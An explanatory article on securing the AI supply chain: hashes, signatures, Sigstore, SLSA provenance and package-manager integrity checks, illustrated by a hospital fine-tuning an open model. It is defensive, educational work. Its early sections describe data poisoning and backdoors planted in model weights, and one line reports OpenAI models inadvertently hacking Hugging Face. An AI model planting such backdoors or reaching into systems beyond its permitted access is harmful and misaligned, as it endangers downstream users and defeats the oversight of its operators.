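# Securing the AI software supply chain: signed packages, mirrored sources and data provenance

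## What goes into an AI system and how hashes and signatures protect it

The supply chain of an AI system is everything from outside that the system depends on: the data that shaped its model, the model itself, the software that runs it, and the machines and services underneath. Few organizations make all of this themselves. Most download artifacts, which are files that somebody publishes for others to use, and an attacker may have replaced any file they download. Supply chain security aims to prevent such substitutions, or at least detect them. Most of its methods build on two cryptographic tools, the hash and the digital signature.

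Suppose a hospital receives thousands of patient messages and wants software to sort them, so that a report of chest pain reaches a nurse before a question about parking. It downloads an open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers (the weights) for anyone to run. The download comes from a model hub, a public service such as Hugging Face that stores and serves models and datasets. The hospital's engineers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the hospital's past messages and a public collection of medical questions. They use Python packages from PyPI, the language's main registry, and run the training on GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, rented from a cloud company.

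### The six kinds of component

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides an AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), co-sealed the guidance.

The hospital's own training data comes from patients, who wrote the messages, and from staff, who labeled them by urgency. The public collection comes from strangers who wrote the original questions, gathered them and labeled them. Any of these people could plant examples, and so could anyone with write access to the storage. Changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning. A poisoned model might, for instance, treat every message that mentions a certain drug as routine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the size of datasets makes poisoning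 hard to detect, especially when the data was already bad at the source. Data also changes without any attacker. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a vendor may change how it cleans its data, or a web crawler how it drops duplicates, and the dataset's name and version won't reflect it.

A company with a lot of computing power usually trains the base model, but others may have modified the copy that the hospital finds on a hub. People publish fine-tuned versions, merge several models into one, or quantize them, storing the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these steps writes new weights, and whoever does it could insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Attackers can also exploit the file format. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework,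 has relied on Python's pickle format for saving models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. The paper also cites research on configuration files that start code during loading while the weights stay untouched, and on repositories that imitate the names of popular models.

Of the parts of an AI system, software has the most suppliers. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects that AI systems use in production and found that they declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, which is too much for a hospital to review. An attacker who takes over one maintainer's account, or the service that builds one package, can reach everyone who installs the next version.

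The hospital's infrastructure consists of the cloud company's storage and job scheduling, and the container images (packaged copies of an operating system with the needed libraries installed) in which the training runs. Engineers often start from an image published by a chip maker such as NVIDIA. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when NVIDIA patches one of these images, the change reaches every training job and running service that inherits from it. A malicious change would spread the same way. The hardware beneath this layer comes from chip designers, factories and server assemblers, and includes its own drivers and firmware, the low-level programs that operate a chip. Those programs receive updates for years after the sale, which gives attackers further chances to alter them.

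Third-party services might include a firm that labels messages for the hospital, or a hosted filter that screens the model's replies. The provider can suffer a breach, pass on a weakness from its own suppliers, or share machines with a hostile customer. The hospital can fingerprint a model on its own disk, as it can its other software, but a remote service returns only answers and gives the hospital no file to fingerprint. The provider can therefore replace the model without notice.

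Jaushin Lee, who heads the security vendor Zentera Systems, says in the Help Net Security interview *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that most active incidents occur in developer workflows and public package repositories, while altered model weights appear mainly in research demonstrations. Roughly a hundred malicious models turned up on Hugging Face in 2024, but they carried ordinary code that ran on loading. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, classes such code as executable malware, separate from a backdoor learned in the weights.

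### Hashes: is the file unchanged?

Once the model file is on its disk, the hospital can use a hash to check that the file is unchanged and a signature to check who published it. It also needs to find out whether the file is safe to use, which neither a hash nor a signature can establish.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common one, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a five-letter word or a 40-gigabyte model. The result is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single letter of the input produces a very different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

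*Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard for federal agencies, defines two properties that hash functions should have. A hash function is one-way if nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial would take around 2^128 attempts. Collision resistance protects the hospital even against an attacker who prepares both files. Without it, the attacker could submit a harmless model for review, wait until the hospital approved its hash, and then deliver a harmful model with the same hash.

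To use a hash, the hospital computes it from the downloaded file and compares it with a reference value. The protection this gives depends on where the reference value came from. Suppose the hub's page lists it next to the download link. An intruder who can write to the hub replaces the file F with another file F′ and the listed hash with H(F′). The hospital downloads F′, finds that its hash matches the listing, and loads the intruder's model. The comparison would catch a damaged download, or tampering by someone who controlled a copy of the file but not the listing. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the page. Break-ins at hubs do happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

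The hospital is safer if it gets the reference hash from a different source than the file, such as the developer's own website, because an attacker would then have to control both. It can also record the hash at the first download and check later downloads against it, which catches later changes but not a file that was bad from the start. Because a hash matches only one file, each new version of the model or a package needs a new reference hash from a source the hospital trusts. This is hard to manage by hand for thousands of packages.

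### Signatures: who published it?

With a digital signature, the hospital needs to learn one thing about a publisher and can then check every later release. The publisher generates two linked numbers, a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing and checking then work as follows, where H is the hash function:

- The publisher computes signature = Sign(private key, H(file)) and releases the signature with the file.
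- The hospital hashes its own copy and computes Verify(public key, H(file), signature), which comes out as valid or invalid.

RSA, one of the methods that NIST approves, shows why the public key is enough for checking but not for signing. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, the publisher multiplies two primes, 61 and 53, to get 3233, and derives from them a public exponent, 17, and a private exponent, 2753. If the file's hash is 2790, the publisher signs it by raising 2790 to the power 2753, dividing by 3233 and keeping the remainder, 65, as the signature. The hospital knows only 3233 and 17. It raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and gets the remainder 2790, which matches the hash it computed from its own copy. If someone had altered the file, the hospital would have computed a different hash, which would not match the 2790 recovered from the signature, and the check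 would fail.

To sign an altered file, the attacker needs the private exponent. The direct way to find it is to factor 3233 into 61 and 53, which is easy for a number this small. Real RSA keys use numbers of 2,048 bits or more, and real schemes also pad the hash before signing it. NIST also approves ECDSA, which signs a hash too, and EdDSA, which in its basic form takes the whole message as input.

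All these methods rely on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, an assumption that can weaken. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods.

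Once the file is signed, the intruder who can write to the hub can no longer succeed by replacing the file and its listed hash, because the old signature does not match the new file and the intruder cannot make a new one. Deleting the signature may still work if the hospital's software accepts unsigned files. Offering an old version with a known flaw may also work, because the developer's signature on it is still valid.

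### Certificates

The hospital also has to know whose public key it is using. Anyone can generate a key pair, and NIST gives the example of a person who signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The intruder could likewise sign F′ with a new private key and post the matching public key on the hub under the developer's name. If the hospital takes the key from the hub, it has the same problem as with the listed hash.

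A certificate addresses this. It is a short document that contains a public key and its owner's name. A certification authority, an organization that checks identities, signs it. The hospital verifies the authority's signature, then uses the developer's public key from the certificate to verify the signature on the model. The authority's public key has to reach the hospital by a trusted route, usually inside the operating system or the verification tool. So the hospital needs a few keys in advance instead of one for each publisher.

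An authority can make mistakes, or an intruder can trick it into certifying the wrong person. Some systems therefore enter certificates in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions but no deletions. The real owner of a name can search the log for certificates that should not exist. The hospital's software also has to check for the name it expects as well as a valid signature, because the owner of a look-alike repository may hold a genuine certificate under another name.

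### Hash trees

Models and datasets often consist of many files, and signing each one separately would create a signature per file to store and check. A publisher could instead sign one list of all the hashes, but checking a single file would then require the whole list, which is 32 megabytes for a million files with SHA-256.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. For a set of eight files, the publisher hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) to get four values. Hashing those in pairs gives two values, and hashing the two together gives one, the root. The publisher signs only the root. To prove that file 3 belongs to the set, the publisher supplies three values: the hash of file 4, the combined hash of files 1 and 2, and the combined hash of files 5 to 8. The hospital hashes its copy of file 3, then hashes the result together with each of these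 values in turn. If the final hash equals the signed root, file 3 belongs to the set. To pass off a different file 3, an attacker would have to find a collision at one of these steps.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of files that the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, files, so proving that one file belongs to a signed set of a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes (640 bytes), plus the signature on the root. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for website certificates, gives similar sizes, with 12 hashes (384 bytes) for about 2,500 entries and 23 hashes (736 bytes) for about 4.4 million. It also puts one byte in front of the data at the bottom of the tree and a different byte at the levels above, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate value as an entry. Transparency logs use the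 same structure to prove that they contain a given entry.

### Is it safe?

The hospital can check its download correctly and still end up with a harmful model. Five things could go wrong with the download, and different checks catch different problems.

| What happens | Hash listed beside the file | Hash of the real file, obtained separately | Signature checked against the expected publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
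| The download arrives damaged | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An intruder replaces the file and the listed hash | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The hospital picks a look-alike repository | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A thief steals the publisher's private key and signs an altered file | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Someone poisoned the training data before release | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

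An attacker who steals a signing key can sign any file, and it will pass the signature check. A hash obtained separately matches only one exact file, which is a reason to use both where possible.

None of the checks can catch the poisoned data, because the publisher hashed and signed the file after the poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise warns that checksums, hashes and signatures verify a dataset only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. Engineers can read an ordinary package's code, or rebuild the package from source and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that neither method works for models, because nobody can infer a model's behavior by inspecting its weights, and two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A hash mismatch therefore does not prove tampering.

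When the hospital fine-tunes the model, the weights change, so the new file has a different hash and the original developer's signature no longer matches it. The hospital is now the publisher of that file, so the staff who install it on the hospital's servers need the hospital's own signature and a record of the base model, data and packages used to make it.

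## Signing packages and recording how they were built

A signature helps the hospital only if the hospital has the publisher's correct public key, and its software comes from thousands of publishers. For decades, developers signed with keys they made themselves and kept for years, and each user had to find the matching public key. Large package registries have since moved to keys that last for minutes and are tied to an identity that another company vouches for, such as a code repository on GitHub. The same system can record where and how a package was built.

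### Long-lived keys

The usual tool for long-lived keys is PGP, a signing program from the 1990s. A developer publishes the public key on a keyserver, a public directory of keys. PyPI let developers upload PGP signatures with their packages until May 2023.

In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft (2023) explained why the registry stopped supporting PGP signatures. In the previous three years, 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures on PyPI. About 30% of those keys were missing from the major keyservers, so users had little chance of finding them. Nearly half of the rest could not be meaningfully checked, because nothing valid tied the key to an identity or because that tie had expired. This left only 36% of the keys that could be. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. PyPI now silently ignores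 any uploaded PGP signature.

In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant disputed the low usage as evidence, arguing that PyPI's administrators had discouraged adoption by signaling for years that they might drop the feature. Another replied that only 4% of uploads carried a signature in 2016, but this doesn't settle the matter because the signals began before then. Still, discouragement can't explain why nearly two thirds of the keys in use were impossible to check.

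The hospital also can't tell from a valid PGP signature which source code the file came from, or whether the developer built it on a clean machine. The signature only shows which key signed the file.

### Signing with an identity

Sigstore is a free signing service that spares developers from keeping keys. It ties a new key to an identity for a few minutes, which is long enough to sign one release. The identity often belongs to a build workflow, a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs on its own machines to test, build and publish a project's code. When a library that the hospital uses publishes a new version this way, the signing goes as follows:

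1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short message that GitHub signs. The token states which repository, workflow file, branch and commit (a saved version of the source code) the run belongs to. Its format is OpenID Connect, or OIDC, which websites also use for "sign in with Google" buttons.
2. The workflow generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
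3. The workflow signs a statement that contains the package's hash, then discards the private key.
4. The signing tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a signed time and a proof that the log contains the entry.

The certificate has long expired by the time the hospital checks the package, but the log's timestamp shows that the package was signed while the certificate was still valid. PyPI's documentation includes the full record for version 4.0.0 of sampleproject, a demonstration package. Its certificate was valid from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 on November 6, 2024, and the log recorded the signature at 22:37:08. Someone who recovered the private key a day later could still sign with it, but the log timestamps for those signatures would fall after the certificate expired.

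The log's proof in that record contains 12 hashes. The hash tree had 25,232,885 entries at the time, and a proof in a tree of that size can need up to 25 hashes, but this entry was at the newest end of the tree, where proofs are shorter.

A program that verifies such a record needs the public keys of Sigstore's authority and log, which usually come with the program. It then checks that:

- the certificate leads back to Sigstore's authority, was valid at the logged time and names the expected identity;
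- the signature matches the statement under the public key in the certificate;
- the statement names the downloaded file, and the hash in it equals the hash of the hospital's copy;
- the statement is of a kind that the program knows how to interpret.

If any check fails, the program should reject the package.

Establishing the expected identity is the hard part, because anyone can get a genuine Sigstore certificate for their own repository. The hospital has to know which repository should publish the library. PyPI's documentation describes two ways to know this, which are learning the identity in advance or accepting the first one seen and requiring it from then on (trust on first use).

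Requiring exactly the same identity doesn't work well, though, because the certificate also names the branch or tag (a label for one version of the code) from which the workflow ran, and many projects create a new tag for each release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, simulated a rule that raises an alert whenever the full identity changes. The rule raised alerts on 75.8% of the packages that had at least two releases signed this way, largely because the branch or tag had changed.

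### Who has to be trusted

With Sigstore, the hospital doesn't have to manage thousands of developers' keys, but it then depends on three services, including GitHub and Fulcio. GitHub, as the identity provider, has to issue tokens only to the right workflows. If an attacker steals a token from a running workflow, Fulcio will issue the attacker a genuine certificate.

Fulcio could issue a certificate to the wrong party. Verification requires a log entry, so a false certificate has to appear in Rekor to pass the checks. But the log only helps detect the false certificate after Fulcio has issued it, and a project that never searches the log for its own name won't notice.

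The hospital also relies on Rekor's operator to record times honestly and to show everyone the same log. Because the log is a hash tree, anyone who kept an earlier root hash can detect a deleted or altered entry. PyPI (2024) says the public log also helps if PyPI itself is compromised. An intruder who replaced a file on PyPI would still lack a logged signature under the project's identity.

LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, lists dependence on a handful of providers among Sigstore's downsides. PGP users were supposed to vouch for each other's keys instead of relying on a central authority. Sigstore is probably still the better choice for the hospital, which could never have collected thousands of keys, but a serious breach at GitHub would affect a large share of signed packages at once.

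### Trusted publishing

The identity token can also replace the long-lived upload token, a secret string that many projects used to store with their build service. Anyone who copied the string could publish under the project's name until somebody revoked it.

With trusted publishing, the project's owner registers once which repository and workflow file may publish the package. At each release, the workflow sends its identity token to the registry. The registry checks GitHub's signature on the token, compares the token with the registered details, and returns a short-lived credential. On Hex, the registry for the Erlang and Elixir languages, the credential lasts 15 minutes and works for one package. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, in December 2023. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, followed in July 2025.

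The method uses the workflow itself as the credential instead of a stored secret, so an attacker who can change what the workflow does can publish a malicious release without stealing anything. The registration can also be weak. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a report that npm had tied registrations to a repository's name, which can pass to a new owner, instead of its permanent ID. npm now cancels registrations that remain unvalidated for 48 hours.

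Trusted publishing alone also doesn't give users a signed record to check. For example, crates.io records the repository, workflow run and commit behind such an upload, but doesn't provide a signed attestation of these details.

### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. Most registries that offer attestations use in-toto, an open format with three main parts. The subject lists files and their hashes, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the details. Since the statement contains the file's hash, nobody can attach it to a different file.

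PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. Build provenance describes how the file was built, using the SLSA framework's format. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it contains the repository and commit, details of the workflow, and how the build ran.

The record for sampleproject 4.0.0 is a publish attestation. These are its main fields:

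| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | sampleproject-4.0.0-py3-none-any.whl |
| SHA-256 hash of the subject | c23e447e…3f391b6b |
| Predicate type | PyPI publish attestation, version 1 |
| Predicate | empty |
| Identity in the certificate | repository pypa/sampleproject on GitHub, workflow file release.yml, branch main |
| Commit in the certificate | 621e4974…e736b3fc |
| Identity provider | GitHub Actions |
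| Certificate valid | November 6, 2024, 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 GMT |
| Log entry | number 147137144, at 22:37:08 GMT |

The predicate is empty because the certificate already names the publisher. The signature covers the statement and a short prefix that gives its format and length, so nobody can pass the statement off as another kind of document.

The publish attestation shows that the workflow release.yml, running at the commit named in the certificate, published the file. It doesn't establish that the file was built from that commit. According to PyPI's documentation, the workflow that publishes a file need not be the one that built it. The publishing workflow could fetch a finished file from a developer's laptop and upload it, and the attestation would look the same. For this reason, PyPI accepts build provenance signed by any workflow in the project's repository, but requires a publish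 attestation to come from the registered workflow.

npm also has something called a publish attestation, but there the registry signs it with its own key, to record that it accepted a file with a given hash under a given name and version. npm provides build provenance separately, signed through Sigstore.

PyPI verifies each attestation at upload and rejects the upload if the signature is invalid, so it avoids storing signatures that nobody can check, as it did with PGP. PyPI doesn't require attestations, and Python's *PEP 740* (2024), the standard that defines them, makes no recommendation on whether registries should.

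### SLSA build levels

Build provenance is only as reliable as the system that generates it, because a developer could write a provenance file by hand and name any commit. SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), an industry framework, grades how well a build process prevents this. Its *Build* track runs from level 0, which offers no guarantees, to level 3.

| Level | What it requires | What it is meant to stop | What remains possible |
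|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A consistent build process, and provenance that the build platform generates automatically. It may be incomplete or unsigned. | Mistakes, such as releasing from a commit that is not in the project's repository | Anyone can forge the provenance |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance itself, and users who check that it is authentic | Changes to the package after the build | Code that runs during the build can interfere with it or with its signing |
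| 3 | A platform that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers of the platform or thieves with stolen credentials | Malicious source code, or a serious flaw in the platform |

Level 1 mostly helps with record-keeping. When the hospital learns of a bug in one commit of a library, it can use the provenance to find which of its installed packages were built from that commit.

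The attack on Codecov, a company that measures how much of a program its tests cover, shows what level 2 adds. Without touching the build, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage from which customers downloaded directly. According to SLSA's specification, provenance would have exposed the file because it didn't come from the expected build and repository. This would have protected only customers who checked for provenance and refused files without it.

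The SolarWinds attackers got into the build platform and installed a program that added malicious behavior to every build. Signing after the build doesn't protect against this, because the file is already malicious. The specification claims only that the higher build levels would have made it harder for such an attacker to forge provenance and remain on the platform.

### Isolation and the signing key

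A build runs code from outside the project, including compilers, test tools and their dependencies. On a level 2 platform, this code may run on the same machine that holds the identity token. A malicious test tool could then read the token from memory, get a certificate from Fulcio and sign a file of the attacker's choice. The provenance would name the right repository and workflow, and every signature check would pass.

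An attacker can also tamper with a release through the build cache. Build services keep copies of downloaded packages so that later runs go faster. If the release workflow shares its cache with an unimportant workflow, such as one that tests strangers' proposed changes, an attacker can use that workflow to alter a cached package that the next release then uses.

Level 3 requires the platform to make both routes impossible. Under SLSA's conditions, a build must not insert false entries into a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or affect the environment of a later build. Signing therefore has to happen outside the build, in a part of the system that observes the build but that its steps can't reach. npm's provenance meets level 2, and in May 2026 attackers used both routes against TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages.

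In SLSA's terms, the hospital trusts every developer who can influence the build at level 2, and trusts the platform at level 3. On GitHub, a project reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, which shifts some of the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. The certificate then names the shared workflow as the signer and gives the project's repository in a separate field, so a careful user checks both. Few projects seem to use a shared workflow from another repository. The two fields differed for one of the 145 packages in Santos-Grueiro's first sample, which covered five registries.

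A level 3 package can still contain malicious code. If the project builds in a compromised dependency, the platform will record the build accurately and sign it. SLSA also grades each package separately from its dependencies. For the AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, each of the 11,508 packages would have its own level.

### The source track

The build track takes the source code as given, so it doesn't cover attacks on the source itself. A contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used legitimate access to its repository to add a commit that redirected money to the contractor. Attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the PHP language and inserted two malicious commits. A level 3 platform would have built all three commits as written.

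Early drafts of SLSA had a single four-level scale that included source code requirements. Version 1.0 dropped those requirements to focus on builds, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate source track. An attestation in this track records which accounts took part in adding a commit to the repository, whether the project's review requirements were met, and whether branch protection (rules against direct changes to the main version) was active. Level 2 covers the code's history and provenance, and level 3 requires the technical controls to stay in force continuously.

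According to SLSA's overview of the tracks, the repository's owner alone decides what the proper process is, and users judge whether it meets their standards. A project with a single maintainer can therefore produce correct source attestations for a process with no review. The hospital gets evidence of how the code was handled, but still has to decide whether that is good enough for software that sorts patients' messages.

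### PyPI, npm, RubyGems and Linux distributions

The table, drawn mostly from Nesbitt's survey, shows what publishers and registries were signing in late 2026. It does not cover whether anyone's software checks those signatures, and pip and npm do not check attestations during an ordinary installation.

| Where | What is signed | Who signs | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | A publish attestation for each file | The project's workflow, through Sigstore | Yes, for projects that use trusted publishing from GitHub Actions with PyPI's standard upload tool |
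| PyPI | SLSA build provenance | A workflow in the project's repository, through Sigstore | No |
| npm | Every package | The registry, with its own key | Yes, since April 2023 |
| npm | SLSA build provenance | The project's workflow, through Sigstore | Yes, with trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab; otherwise the developer has to request it |
| RubyGems | An attestation for the package | The project's workflow, through Sigstore | Not in the stable version; automatic on GitHub Actions in version 4.1, in beta in late October |
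| RubyGems | The package itself | The author, with a personal certificate | No, and authors rarely do it |
| Debian and Fedora | The packages in the distribution | The distribution, with its archive key | Yes |

npm's signature on every package sounds stronger than it is. It shows that the file is the one npm received, which protects the hospital against a tampered mirror (a copy of the registry on another server). If a thief uploads a package with a stolen token, npm signs that package in the same way.

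Linux distributions can offer more evidence of how a package was built because they build it themselves. A vetted packager uploads source code, and the distribution compiles it on its machines and signs the result with its archive key. Anyone with an account can upload packages to PyPI, npm or RubyGems from any computer. Attestations are meant to give users of these open registries some of the same evidence.

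Other sources have less. Maven Central, the main Java registry, still requires a PGP signature on every file. conda-forge, a community channel that many scientific Python users rely on, does not sign packages or provide attestations. If the hospital's engineers install from conda-forge, the installer checks each download against a hash from the channel's own index. That hash has the same weakness as one listed beside the file.

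Users can now see the difference more easily on PyPI. In July, PyPI (2026) announced a Security tab for each project, following recommendations that the Open Source Security Foundation had commissioned from designers who interviewed package users. The tab, which went live in early November, shows a release as having full provenance only if every file has an attestation from a trusted publisher or a SLSA build. It also warns when provenance is incomplete or inconsistent, or when a project that used to have it no longer does.

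A user who doesn't want to rely on the original build platform can rebuild a package from source and compare the result with the published version. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried this automatically in a study of 34,005 packages from crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, using only information available through the registry. They counted a rebuild as a match if the files were identical or differed only in details that do not affect the code, such as timestamps or documentation. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. The main obstacle was finding the right commit.

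Attestations include the commit but not everything needed to rebuild a package, such as the exact versions of all the build tools. Solarin and colleagues also found that most of the advantage of attested packages came from the better habits of the projects that adopt attestations. Most of the remaining mismatches had innocent causes, such as build tools that the project had not pinned to specific versions. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of tampering. A successful rebuild is still good evidence that the package matches its public source.

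### How many packages have attestations

Estimates of how many packages have attestations differ widely because studies count different packages. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package they listed and found attestations, or the equivalent trusted publishing record on crates.io, for 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Their count includes many packages that hardly anyone uses or maintains.

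Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. These figures cover only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and count a package as having provenance if any one of those releases has an attestation. One of the samples also favors projects that publish often, which tend to automate their releases. On RubyGems, about 6% of the sampled releases had a Sigstore signature.

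The hospital's share probably lies between these two estimates, because its main libraries release new versions often but depend on many small packages that don't. Complexity is one barrier to adoption. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, co-authored by Sivana Hamer, that identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles.

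## What package managers check when they download

An attestation on PyPI protects the hospital only if the hospital's own machines check it before the package runs. The package manager, the program that finds, downloads and installs packages, is the natural place for that check. Few package managers check signatures by default, and many will install a file that an intruder has altered on the server.

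### From command to running code

Suppose an engineer types `pip install transformers` to get a popular library for running language models. pip is Python's standard package manager. The command starts a chain of four steps:

1. pip asks PyPI which versions of the library exist and chooses one, then does the same for every package that the library needs. Developers call this resolution.
2. pip downloads a file for each chosen package, or takes it from a cache on the machine.
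3. pip unpacks the files. Where PyPI offers only source code, pip first runs the package's build code to produce something it can install.
4. The library's code runs when the hospital's program loads it.

Code from a package can run earlier than this list suggests, because pip sometimes has to run a package's build code during resolution to learn what the package depends on. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, points out that this code has the same permissions as the user who started the installation. On an engineer's laptop, it could read the passwords for the hospital's cloud storage.

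A package manager can check something at each of the first three steps. During resolution, it can restrict itself to versions that the hospital has already approved. After downloading a file, it can compare the hash with a reference value or verify a signature. Before installing, it can block the package's own scripts. npm blocks these scripts by default in version 12, available since July 2026, so developers have to approve the packages whose scripts may run. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*, the vulnerability researcher Paul McCarty predicts that many developers will approve the scripts blindly because they need the build to finish. The block also doesn't stop malicious code that runs when a program loads the package.

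The package manager also has to install the same bytes it checked. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reports that Debian recently fixed a flaw in how APT, its package manager, did this. If a redirect gave two downloads the same address, APT could merge them. When APT then retried a download, an attacker on the network could replace the package after verification and run code with full control of the machine.

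### A simulated malicious server

Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, tested in *Package managers have an integrity problem* whether 25 package managers would detect malicious code that a server had added to legitimate packages. Each package manager ran its install command on a small sample project in a container. The test routed all traffic through mitmproxy, a program that can read and rewrite web traffic, to insert the malicious code. The container accepted mitmproxy's certificate, so HTTPS (the encryption that protects web connections) did not block the altered packages, just as it wouldn't if an intruder had taken over the real server. An attack counted as successful if the sample project ran the malicious code.

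Ryan assumed that the attacker could control any web-facing server, but not the private signing keys stored behind it. Composer, the PHP package manager, gets package information from the Packagist registry and the packages themselves from GitHub, so the simulated attacker controlled both.

The test covered each package manager with and without a lockfile, a file that fixes the exact version of every package in a project and often records each package's hash. Developers disagree about whether a project should publish its lockfile with its code, so both cases are common.

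| Did hashes stop the altered packages? | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Yes, even without a lockfile | Go, vcpkg |
| Yes, if the project had a lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Only with a lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, NuGet, pip, Pub |
| No, or the tool has no suitable lockfile | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

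Signature verification was weaker, with only Go doing it by default. Bundler, Gem, Gradle, Maven, npm and NuGet could do it with extra configuration. Another nine, including pip, uv and Poetry, had missing or incomplete verification code, and the remaining nine, including Conda, had no signatures to check. By default, Maven ignores even the PGP signatures that its registry requires.

Many developers probably don't know what their package manager checks. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) reports that all the developers it covers trusted their package manager to check lockfile hashes automatically and did not check them themselves. Pip and Conda users can't rely on their tools to do this.

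The results apply to the default behavior of the latest versions, in sample projects that followed each tool's quickstart guide. Other configurations could do better or worse. The test doesn't cover malicious releases from a stolen developer account. Ryan says attacks through developers are more common, but expects attackers to turn to the registries if developers become harder targets. The experiment therefore measures readiness for attacks on registries, which may become more common, and provides little evidence of how recent attacks worked.

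The weakness has been known since at least 2008, when Cappos, Samuel and colleagues studied ten package managers in *A Look In the Mirror* and found that an attacker on the network or running a malicious mirror could exploit all of them.

### The tools that AI projects use

Most of the hospital's AI software is written in Python, and its engineers might install it with any of four common tools. Of these, uv and Poetry protect them with the least effort, because both create a lockfile with hashes as part of normal use and check later downloads against it. uv also has commands that imitate pip's, but these don't use its lockfile.

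Conda, popular for scientific software, needed extra steps in Ryan's test. For example, an engineer can export an explicit list of files with their hashes and install from that list. A project that mixes Conda and pip needs hashes for both, because neither tool checks the other's packages.

pip does compare each download with a hash, but the hash comes from PyPI along with the download link, so pip's *Secure installs*, part of the tool's documentation, treats this comparison as protection against damaged downloads only. For protection against tampering, the hospital has to keep the hashes itself, in a requirements file (a text file that lists the packages to install). The documentation gives this example:

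```
FooProject == 1.2 \
  --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 \
  --hash=sha256:486ea46224d1bb4fb680f34f7c9ad96a8f24ec88be73ea8e5a6c65260e9cb8a7
```

FooProject is an invented name, and the two values are the SHA-256 hashes of the words "hello" and "world". In a real file they would be the hashes of two downloads for version 1.2. A package often has separate files for different operating systems and processors, so the hospital needs one hash for its Linux servers and perhaps another for its engineers' Macs. pip installs the package if the download matches any listed hash, and otherwise stops with an error.

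If the requirements file contains even one hash, pip requires a hash and an exact version for every package it installs, including indirect dependencies. Otherwise, an attacker could use any package without a hash. The `--require-hashes` option enforces this rule even if the file contains no hashes. Version 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes` for projects that combine hashed packages with local folders or code taken directly from a repository. With that option, pip checks only the packages that have hashes, so an attacker could still use the others.

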